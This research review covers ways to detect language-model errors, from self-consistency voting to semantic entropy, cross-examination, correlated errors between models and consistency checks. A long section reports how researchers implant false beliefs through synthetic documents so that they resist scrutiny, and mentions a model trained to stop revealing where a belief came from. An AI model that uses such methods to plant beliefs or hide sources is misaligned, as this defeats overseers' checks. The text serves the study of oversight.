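*Self-consistency* is the method of sampling several answers from one model and taking the most common. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used it on questions that take several steps to solve. They had the model write out its reasoning before each answer, sampled 40 answers, and counted only the final results. If aᵢ is the final result of sample *i*, the method chooses

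the answer *a* for which the most samples have aᵢ = a

One of the paper's questions is about a 60-mile bike trip. Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to work out how far he rode between the stops. When it always picked the most probable next word, it ignored the second stop and answered 60 − 20 = 40. Two of the sampled answers reached 25, one by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. The method relies on different correct routes leading to the same result while mistakes lead to various others. With PaLM, a large Google model of the time, voting among the sampled answers raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

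Voting tests whether the model keeps giving the same answer, but the model never works out what else would be true if Henry had ridden 40 miles. The landlord would be doing much the same if he asked his tenant forty times whether she had been away. Agreement is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that wrong answers vary more than right ones.

Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time. If six wrong answers each come up 10% of the time, the right answer will almost certainly win a vote of 40 samples. But if one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time, that answer will usually win. Voting then lowers the chance of a right answer from 40% to about 25% with 40 samples, and to about 2% with 400. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) examines whether a few samples can show in advance which questions to avoid voting on. It tests the two most obvious signals, the level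 of agreement and the model's uncertainty about each word, and neither works.

Voting often lowers accuracy on hard questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, summarizes results for two models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other.

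Voting helps little on easy questions because the model makes few errors to correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) had a second model pick the most consistent of several answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of 500, with one sample and 99.6% with 15 samples, at about 15 times the cost. Loo considers this wasteful. The extra samples did remove four fifths of the errors, but that is at most eight answers. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved by only 0.4% on questions that combine facts from several documents, even with 20 samples.

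### Measuring how much the answers vary

A program can count votes only if the answers are short enough to compare. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) extended the idea to longer texts, such as biographies. The program samples 20 more texts from the same prompt, and a language model judges whether each sample supports each sentence of the original text. A sentence's score is the share of samples that don't support it. If a biography says a man was born in Leeds and 14 of the 20 samples don't support this, the sentence's score is 0.7.

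They tried this on 238 texts by GPT-3, in which 73% of the sentences contained an error. When the program ranked the sentences by score, it put the faulty ones first with an average precision of about 93%, compared with 73% for a random order. As an external test, the researchers replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the relevant Wikipedia article. The program detected faulty sentences about as well as before, but its scores for whole texts matched human ratings better, with a correlation of 0.86 instead of 0.78.

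Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much the answers to a question vary in meaning. They sample ten answers and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong in one group if each implies the other, which a language model judges. If p(c) is the share of the answers in group *c*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

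Suppose that somebody asks what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Seven of the ten answers name the protein KRAS G12C, which is right, and three name KRAS G12D. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), or 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Without the grouping, a model that stated one fact in ten different ways would also get 2.30. (The main version of the method weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it, but this simpler version works about as well.)

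The program can group answers incorrectly. The researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The program put these answers in separate groups and reported that the model was uncertain.

Researchers usually rate such methods by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Suppose two right answers have entropies of 0 and 0.61, and two wrong answers have entropies of 0.33 and 1.5. The right answer has the lower entropy in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

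Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. They state that it does not help when a model consistently repeats a falsehood learned from its training data.

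### Asking about the parts of an answer

A *verification question* tests one part or implication of an earlier answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use such questions in four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft to fit its answers.

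When someone asked ChatGPT for politicians born in New York, its list included Hillary Clinton. If she belongs on the list, she must have been born in New York. But when asked "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", the model answered Chicago, so the revised list left her out.

The method can work because a model sometimes gets a fact wrong in a long answer but right when asked for it directly. In lists of this kind by Llama 65B, a model Meta released in 2023, only about 17% of the names were right. But when the researchers asked about each name separately, the model answered about 70% of the questions correctly.

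The model must not see its draft during the third step, because it is likely to repeat any error in it. When Llama answered the questions with the draft in view, 29% of the names in its revised lists were right, compared with 36% when it saw only the questions. A question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" can also reintroduce an error. In tests, ChatGPT tended to agree with such questions whether or not the statement was true, and open questions worked better.

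The revised lists were more accurate mainly because they were much shorter. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) proposes counting separately how often a check corrects a wrong answer and how often it makes a right one wrong, because overall accuracy shows only the difference between the two.

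A check can also lead a model to reject a correct statement if the question tests something that doesn't follow from it. In an example from Dhuliawala and colleagues, the draft says that the United States annexed Texas in 1845. The model then asks itself when Texas seceded from Mexico and answers 1836. They say the system should detect an inconsistency, but both dates are right because Texas was an independent republic in between.

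Even when the questions are good, the answers come from the same memory as the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm wrong answers if it has no outside data, especially in specialized fields such as engineering.

### Cross-examining a model

Chain-of-Verification chooses all its questions before answering any of them, whereas *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) allows follow-up questions. One model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, about a claim the examinee has made. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before it decides whether the claim is correct. The same model can play both parts with different instructions.

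In one examination, the claim was that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. The examiner asked whether emperors commonly wore beards, and the examinee said they didn't. The examiner then asked whether any records or paintings showed Augustus with a beard. The examinee said there were none, and the examiner rejected the claim. If Augustus had been known for his beard, somebody would probably have depicted it, so the second question was a proper consequence test, except that the answer came from the examinee itself.

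With ChatGPT in both roles, the researchers ran three examinations of each claim and took the majority verdict. On one set of factual questions, this method rejected 84% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it rejected were false. When they instead asked ChatGPT whether it was sure, it withdrew 36% of its false claims.

Much of this success came from repeating the examination. When GPT-3 examined its own answers to real Google searches, a single examination had an F1 score of 0.69 with follow-up questions and 0.68 without them, while a vote over three examinations scored 0.78.

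Cohen and colleagues also read 96 of the examinations. ChatGPT had asked about an implication of the claim in 87.5% of the cases where it correctly detected an error. But some implications are poor tests. To check whether Ben Affleck directed the film *The Town*, an examiner asked whether he was known for directing any films. The expected answer is yes if the claim is true, but also if he directed only other films. The researchers say they don't know whether the examiners based their verdicts on the answers.

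In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned many false facts that agree with each other. For example, one model stated that an octahedron has eight vertices. When the examiner asked how many it has, the model repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each. The two wrong answers are consistent because both are true of a cube, and together they imply the correct total number of edges for an octahedron (8 × 3 / 2 = 12).

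Asking how many faces an octahedron has could have exposed the mistaken claim that it has eight vertices. In a solid of this kind, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. A solid with eight vertices and 12 edges would therefore have six faces, but an octahedron has eight, as its name indicates. However, the examiner would have needed to know to ask about faces, and a model in which researchers had thoroughly implanted the false belief might have answered six.

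### Working backwards from the answer

*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes the most direct use of an answer's consequences. The method assumes an answer is right, hides one of the facts in the question, and asks the model to recover that fact.

In one example, Jackie has 10 apples, Adam has 8, and the model has to say how many more Jackie has. Its sampled answers include 18 and 2. To test 18, the method replaces Jackie's 10 with X and adds the statement that Jackie has 18 more apples than Adam. X should then be 26, which doesn't match the original 10. With 2 as the answer, X is 10, which does match. The method repeats this test several times for each candidate answer and chooses the one that recovers the hidden numbers most often.

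This check has an advantage over verification questions because the hidden number comes from the question, not from the model's memory. But the model can make the same mistake in both directions. In the example, the model recovered the 10 four times from the right answer, but also once from the wrong answer, presumably because it took 8 away from 18.

Some facts in a question are useless for testing the answer. Weng and colleagues describe a woman who works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday for $13 an hour, and ask what she earned at the weekend. The answer is $169, but it can't be used to work out Friday's hours because weekend pay doesn't depend on them. The method therefore hides each number in turn instead of relying on one.

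When OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved school maths problems, backward checking raised its accuracy from 60.8% to 65.1%. Voting alone raised it to 78.0%, and combining the two raised it only to 78.3%. For questions without numbers to hide, the researchers asked the model whether the answer and all the stated facts could be true together. The gains on these questions were mostly smaller.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

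A *self-consistent error* is a wrong answer that a model repeats every time it is sampled. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for such errors in answers to science questions (SciQ) and general knowledge questions (TriviaQA). They first took the model's answer when it always picked the most probable next word. If that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more with some randomness. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

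They did this with nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model gets 30 out of 100 questions wrong inconsistently and 10 wrong in the same way every time, while a large model gets 5 and 10 wrong. Repeated sampling could expose three quarters of the small model's errors but only a third of the large model's.

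Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate right answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
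| Probe of the model | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe of the model and of a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict whether an answer is correct, using the numbers a model computes internally as it processes the text.

The low figure for semantic entropy partly follows from the definition. Self-consistent errors have an entropy of zero or close to it, and entropy can't be negative, so right answers can at best tie with them, for an AUROC of 0.5. Any variation among the right answers lowers that figure. Across four models and both question sets, the AUROC for semantic entropy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The methods in the other rows also did much worse on self-consistent errors, and their results are more informative because these methods don't measure agreement.

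High agreement can be a poor reason for confidence. Althoubi cites Ding's study of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on the GPQA-Diamond questions. Even when more than 80% of the model's sampled answers agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. This figure is rough because the data came from students' coursework that didn't record the exact model version. Some of the agreement also came from the position of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%.

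### How reasoning affects repeated errors

Many current models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It would be natural to expect this to make their errors easier to detect, but Althoubi found that it makes wrong answers more alike. He used two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can run with its reasoning on or off, so he could compare each model with itself. He sampled eight answers to every problem in five sets and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

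C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers to a problem and nₐ is the number of those that give a particular result. If there are five wrong answers, of which three are 12 and two are 15, C is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4), or 0.4.

With reasoning on, C was higher in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it was 0.51 with reasoning and 0.38 without. But with reasoning, the model also solved many problems that it otherwise got wrong, so C might have risen only because the errors that vary most were removed. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. C was still higher with reasoning in all nine cases that had enough problems.

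Voting remained at least as useful overall, because reasoning also left fewer problems for it to get wrong. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors made with one sample, whether or not the models reasoned. But it is harder for an overseer to use agreement to decide whether to trust a particular answer, because the remaining errors are more likely to be repeated across samples.

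Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, with eight models on five sets of problems, and none of the 280 combinations was reliably better than a plain vote. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, answers with a high probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but less likely to be right when it was on.

### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

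Tan and colleagues propose using a second model to catch self-consistent errors. Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 70B seemed to make different self-consistent errors. Llama consistently made the same error as Qwen on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a self-consistent error.

In their method, the second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe predicts from its internal numbers whether the answer is right. The final score is a weighted average of this prediction and the one from the first model's probe:

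score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

The last row of the table above shows the result for Llama 3.1 8B, with Qwen2.5 14B as the second model. The improvement depends on which model is second. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. With the larger Llama, the best weight λ was 0.85, so most of that score came from the second model. This suggests that part of the gain came from the second model's greater knowledge rather than from comparing two different models. The probes also need training on answers already marked right or wrong, and they do worse on a different set of questions.

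Larger surveys have found much more overlap between models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set of questions, most of which had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their shared errors, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

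Random choice is a low baseline, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, for people as well as for models. The 60% is compatible with the 9.6%, since Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. If the second model is wrong on a quarter of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it repeats only 15% of the first model's errors. Tan and colleagues' figure should be lower still, because they required the second model to repeat the error consistently, and their questions had no list of options.

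A second model's agreement is weaker evidence when the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the second model agrees with 85% of the first model's right answers. If it also repeats 9.6% of the wrong ones, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 8.9 and raises an overseer's confidence in an answer from 50% to 90%. If it repeats 40% of the wrong ones, the ratio is 2.1 and confidence rises only to 68%.

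Newer evidence suggests that even a very different kind of model may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares Jev, a model built for making decisions, with language models that grade work against a set of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, and the correlation remained with more capable versions. The researchers measured errors against human ratings and couldn't tell whether the models had learned the same biases or the raters had followed unwritten conventions.

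Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others. The marker accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also marked down more accurate models for correct answers to questions it got wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring these errors for each pair of models on questions with known answers before relying on one to check the other.

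## Whether a model can find its own false belief from the consequences

If a model's wrong answers are consistent with each other, as they were for the octahedron, asking about the consequences of one of them may not reveal the error. Some self-consistent errors may be like this, but they are hard to study because nobody knows which related facts the model also has wrong. Researchers have therefore given models false beliefs on purpose, so that they know exactly what is false and can check whether the model's answers about the consequences fit the falsehood or the truth.

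Here, a model believes a claim if it consistently answers and acts as if the claim were true. In an example from *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a model that believes astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025 should also expect astronomy textbooks to change in 2026. An *implanted belief* is a false statement that researchers have trained or prompted a model to treat as true.

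### Three ways to implant a belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three methods, mostly on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One of the false facts they used is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C).

The simplest method is to put the false fact in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. The researchers had another model write 20 persuasive versions and used the one that worked best.

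Editing changes the model's parameters directly. An editing program finds the layer that stores an association, such as the one between baking cakes and 350°F, and alters it so that the same words lead to 450°F. It is meant to leave everything else alone, which is a problem when other facts should change too. A model edited to give Harriet Tubman's birthplace as Barnstable, Massachusetts, should also stop saying that she was born in Maryland. Researchers call these further changes *ripple effects*. In 2023, Roi Cohen and others found that editing methods often changed a fact without changing the facts that depend on it. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that their edits often implanted one aspect of a false fact, or one of its consequences, without the rest.

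*Synthetic document finetuning*, which Rowan Wang and others described in April 2025, imitates the way a model learns facts in the first place. (Finetuning is further training of a finished model.) It has three steps:

1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true. It includes background, supporting arguments and likely implications.
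2. A language model thinks up kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles, then writes thousands of them and revises them.
3. The researchers train the target model on these documents as if they were ordinary text from the web.

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, which cost about $80 to generate. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, partly to keep the model from bringing up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

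### Whether the consequences follow the belief

The researchers implanted 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its original training data ends.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
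| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his "Liberation Day" tariffs before they took effect |

The cake temperature counts as egregious. The last grade is the weakest test. Its false claims say that surprising news events did not happen, so even a model with no extra training treated them as likely. The published list also contains at least one mistake, because it includes the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers, which did happen.

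*Belief depth* is the researchers' term for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. To measure it, they checked whether the model used the fact when nobody had asked about it, with three kinds of probe:

- A *downstream task* is a job for which the fact matters, such as writing the code for a smart oven.
- A *causal-implication* question asks about something the fact would affect, without mentioning the fact. For the cakes, the researchers asked about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries.
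- A *Fermi estimate* asks for a quantity that would be different if the fact were true. The researchers asked for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last, and hotter ovens wear out sooner.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one. Ambiguous answers did not count. Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents affected all three kinds of answer, although less reliably when the fact was egregious. A model that had learned the inverse cube law changed its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Prompting worked about as well on these probes, but editing mostly failed.

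An overseer who saw only the final figures would often miss the false belief. Suppose a bakery has ten ovens that cost $20,000 each. Replacing them costs $20,000 a year if they last ten years, and $25,000 a year if the extra heat shortens their life to eight. A rough estimate of a maintenance budget could easily be off by more than that $5,000 difference for other reasons. The judging model therefore looked for details in the reasoning that fit only the false version, such as 450°F.

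One published example of the difficulty used the false fact that traders unconsciously prefer prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Researchers asked models how much tuition universities in the northeastern United States earn from graduate programmes that combine psychology and quantitative finance. The model trained on synthetic documents cited the invented research and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the edited model, which did not use the false fact.

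### What scrutiny did

Slocum and colleagues then tried to get the models to notice the falsehood. They used a system prompt that began "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles. They showed the model a text containing the implanted fact and asked what was wrong with the text. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with the model for four turns and point out contradictions.

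Prompted models often gave up the false fact under this pressure. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, except for some of the egregious facts. Telling a model that its training had included something false made only a slight difference.

The debates were a weaker challenge than they sound. In one, the model's false belief was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022, by 52% to 48%. They had rejected it. The debating model's questions were repeatedly about how such a narrow win could have had such immediate legal effects. But an amendment that passes narrowly is still in force, so a narrow margin is no evidence against the claim. The false story also included strong opposition in suburban Camden County. A map would show that Kansas has no county of that name, but the debating model's replies repeated it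 without challenge.

More reasoning did not help either. The researchers implanted six of the false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and told it to think critically and look for contradictions with other things it knew. They varied the length of its reasoning in four ways, up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. None consistently reduced the false beliefs. In one answer about cakes, the model mentioned that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F. It changed its mind in at most 10% of cases, sometimes from the truth to the falsehood. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning does not reward models for questioning what they firmly believe.

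These models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the result may not hold for current models. The limited evidence on size doesn't suggest that larger models were better at noticing the falsehood. Among Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones held the false beliefs at least as firmly as the smaller ones. But a model trained to look for errors in its own knowledge might behave differently.

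When the researchers directly asked a model whether it had any surprising beliefs, it often named the implanted one. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the model had learned this wording along with the fact. An overseer can't rely on this clue, because whoever writes the documents can leave those words out.

The researchers also looked for signs of the falsehood in the model's internal numbers. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, trained probes to tell false statements from true ones, and tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes identified most of the false facts, but they missed all the events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five events before it. Even a successful probe may be detecting some other trace of the training that implanted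 the fact, rather than the model's disbelief.

### Why most of the beliefs survived

The model learns the consequences of the false belief from the same training documents as the belief itself. If it has seen 450°F in recipes, oven manuals and bakery safety rules, it will give answers about ovens and safety that are consistent with that temperature. When it checks the belief against these answers, it finds no contradiction.

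Slocum and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how varied the documents were while keeping their number at 40,000. The sets ranged from paraphrases of a single description to documents that came from many different prompts and so covered many different situations. More variety made little difference when the researchers asked about the false fact directly, but it gave the belief a much larger effect on the answers to questions about its consequences.

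It also mattered that the documents agreed with each other and stated the false fact clearly, much more than whether they looked realistic or cited well-known institutions. The researchers also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The model could recognize these documents as false when asked about them, but training on them still implanted all but the egregious facts about as well as training on documents without the notice.

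The egregious facts were fragile probably because they have so many consequences that the new documents cannot cover them all. Suppose gravity followed an inverse cube law. For a planet in a circular orbit at distance *r* from the sun, the force needed to keep it in orbit is proportional to *r*/*T*², where *T* is the time it takes to go round once. Setting this equal to the force of gravity gives:

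inverse square law: r/T² ∝ 1/r², so T ∝ r^1.5

inverse cube law: r/T² ∝ 1/r³, so T ∝ r²

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is. Its year should therefore last 5.2^1.5, or 11.9, earth years under an inverse square law of gravity and 5.2², or 27, under an inverse cube law. It actually lasts 11.9, and a model has already learned that figure from many texts. The documents asserting an inverse cube law would have to overwrite or explain away that figure and the corresponding one for every other planet. By contrast, little else would be different if Dustin Johnson had turned down LIV Golf.

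The model with the inverse cube law gave inconsistent answers. It used the law to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. An overseer who gave it only one of these tasks would have been misled.

The effect of training may also weaken for more distant consequences. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found this for political opinions. After training on liberal or conservative conversations, models changed their answers less when the questions were further from the training topics, although the training still changed their results on a separate test of gender bias. If factual beliefs behave the same way, an overseer should ask about consequences that the writer of the documents is unlikely to have thought of.

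A model might also be playing a role in which the fact is true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that this doubt still applies to implanted beliefs, and that testing whether a model holds one is essentially as hard as testing for any other belief. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence against role-play by putting models in situations where repeating the false fact would cause real harm. A model told to pretend the fact was true often dropped it, but models trained on synthetic documents were much more likely to keep it when it was a subtle falsehood or an event before the cutoff.

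### What happens when the model sees outside evidence

In most of these tests the model could not look anything up, so it had to answer from the same memory that contained the false belief. In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues describe what happened when they supplied outside evidence.

The researchers first gave the model separate facts that contradicted the implanted one. The model usually kept its belief and found a way to reconcile the two, often by saying vaguely that the matter required "a nuanced understanding". Like Duhem's physicist, it could always attribute the contradiction to something other than the implanted fact.

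In the next experiment, a simulated web-search agent received a search result containing a full account of the true version. This reduced the false beliefs substantially, and much more than arguments or instructions to be critical had. But when an unmodified model received a search result supporting the false version, it often accepted that too, even though it had known the truth. For most grades of fact, the two effects were about the same size.

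The model followed whatever it read on pages that looked authoritative, so the search results do not show that it recognized the truth. Looking things up can correct or mislead such a model, depending on the sources, so an overseer has to check where the evidence came from. The search results in the experiment were also unusually helpful, since each one described the disputed fact in full. An agent that searched for oven maintenance costs might never see a page about cake temperatures.

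### Putting the false fact in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new round of training for every fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any fact in a marked field of its system prompt. They put a false fact in the field, followed it with a synthetic document that assumed the fact was true, and repeated this for thousands of facts. They then tested the model on facts it had never seen.

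An answer counted towards the *belief rate* only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. An ordinary model often answers as if a false statement in its prompt were true, but cites the prompt as its source. Qwen3-8B's belief rate on simple questions was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

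The new method did nearly as well on causal implications and Fermi estimates as training a separate model on each fact, except for events after the cutoff. The model had no other information about those events, so it tended to credit the prompt. In one test, the field contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the researchers asked how old the company was. The model answered 28, using 2023 as the current year.

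Another of their models, with the same false fact in its prompt, had to explain why Apple's own history puts its founding in Cupertino in 1976. It replied that the confusion came from a rebranding in 2006, when Apple began to call its Cupertino offices its global headquarters. The model had invented this rebranding, an auxiliary assumption that made the evidence fit the false fact.

The beliefs were less stable than those from separate training. In one test, after the user had told the model twice that it was wrong, the unmodified Qwen3-8B still asserted the false fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, and the trained one at the end of 47%. Models trained on a single fact still asserted it more often. Size may also be an obstacle here. Qwen3.6-27B, the largest model in the study, acted on the false facts about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

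Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal numbers partway through its computation into a ranked list of associated words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten. The count averaged 0.53 just after the unmodified model had read a false fact in the field, compared with 0.007 for a true fact. In the trained model the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the count no longer distinguished false facts from true ones. But training had also lowered the count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3. The low count for false facts in the field could therefore partly reflect a general change in how the model handles its system prompt.

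To stop the model from citing the prompt, the researchers added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for acting on the false fact without ever mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate, and on some tests the model nearly matched those trained on a single fact. However, Sutradhar and Roger warn that this trained the model directly on the measure they used to judge it. The model may believe the facts more firmly, or it may only have learned to stop saying where they came from. In one failed run, the belief rate reached 100% because the model had almost stopped writing out its reasoning, which left hardly any text in which it could mention the prompt.

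## Finding errors in models stronger than their evaluators

The researchers who implanted those false beliefs knew which answers were wrong, but an overseer has no answer key for a model that is better than any person at its task. Chess players have been in this position for years. If a grandmaster and a chess program disagree about who is winning, the grandmaster is probably wrong. Anyone can see that the program wins its games, but nobody can mark its individual judgements.

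*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed looking for sets of answers that cannot all be right. In one example, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. Argentina cannot win without surviving the group stage, so its chance of surviving must be at least as high. If the model puts that chance at 40%, someone who knows nothing about football can tell that it has made a mistake.

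### Rules that true answers must obey

The overseer needs two relations. P is a relation between questions, and a person must be able to verify it. Q is a relation that must then hold between the true answers, even if nobody knows what they are. If f(x) is the model's answer to question x, the model is consistent if, for all questions,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the Argentina example, P is the condition that the event in x₁ cannot happen without the event in x₂, and Q is the condition that the probability given for x₁ is no higher than the one given for x₂. Answers of 50% for x₁ and 40% for x₂ violate Q, so at least one of them is wrong, although the rule doesn't show which.

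Software engineers call this approach *metamorphic testing*. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output the tester doesn't know, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) recounts. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 37° can still check that a program gives the same value for 37° and 143°. The rule holds for every angle, so the tester can run millions of tests without looking up any correct answers. Meta, NASA and Google have used the method.

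A check is *sound* if every violation it reports is a real error, and *complete* if it reports every error. Fluri and colleagues mostly chose rules that hold without exception, which makes a check sound but leaves it far from complete. A model passes if it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 60% chance of surviving the group stage, even if both figures are badly wrong.

Rules about ordinary language are harder to get right. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two other language models. One of their rules was that rewording a text should not change whether a given conclusion follows from it. On average, 18% of the tests found a violation, but when the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real errors. A rewording can change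 the meaning slightly, which may change the right answer.

### Testing a superhuman chess program

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that plays chess far better than any person. It evaluates a position with a number between −1 (the player to move will lose) and 1 (the player to move will win), where 0 is a draw. Fluri and colleagues tested it with four rules:

- **Forced move:** If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change who is winning.
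- **Recommended move:** Playing the move that Leela considers best should hardly change the evaluation, which already assumes best play.
- **Position mirroring:** If White and Black exchange positions and it becomes the other side's turn, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Board transformation:** Only pawns and castling make the direction of the board matter. Without them, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.

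The researchers tested the first three rules on 400,000 positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so they tested the fourth rule on 200,000 randomly generated ones. The table shows how often the evaluation changed by more than a given amount when it should have stayed the same.

| Rule | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
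| Board transformation | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
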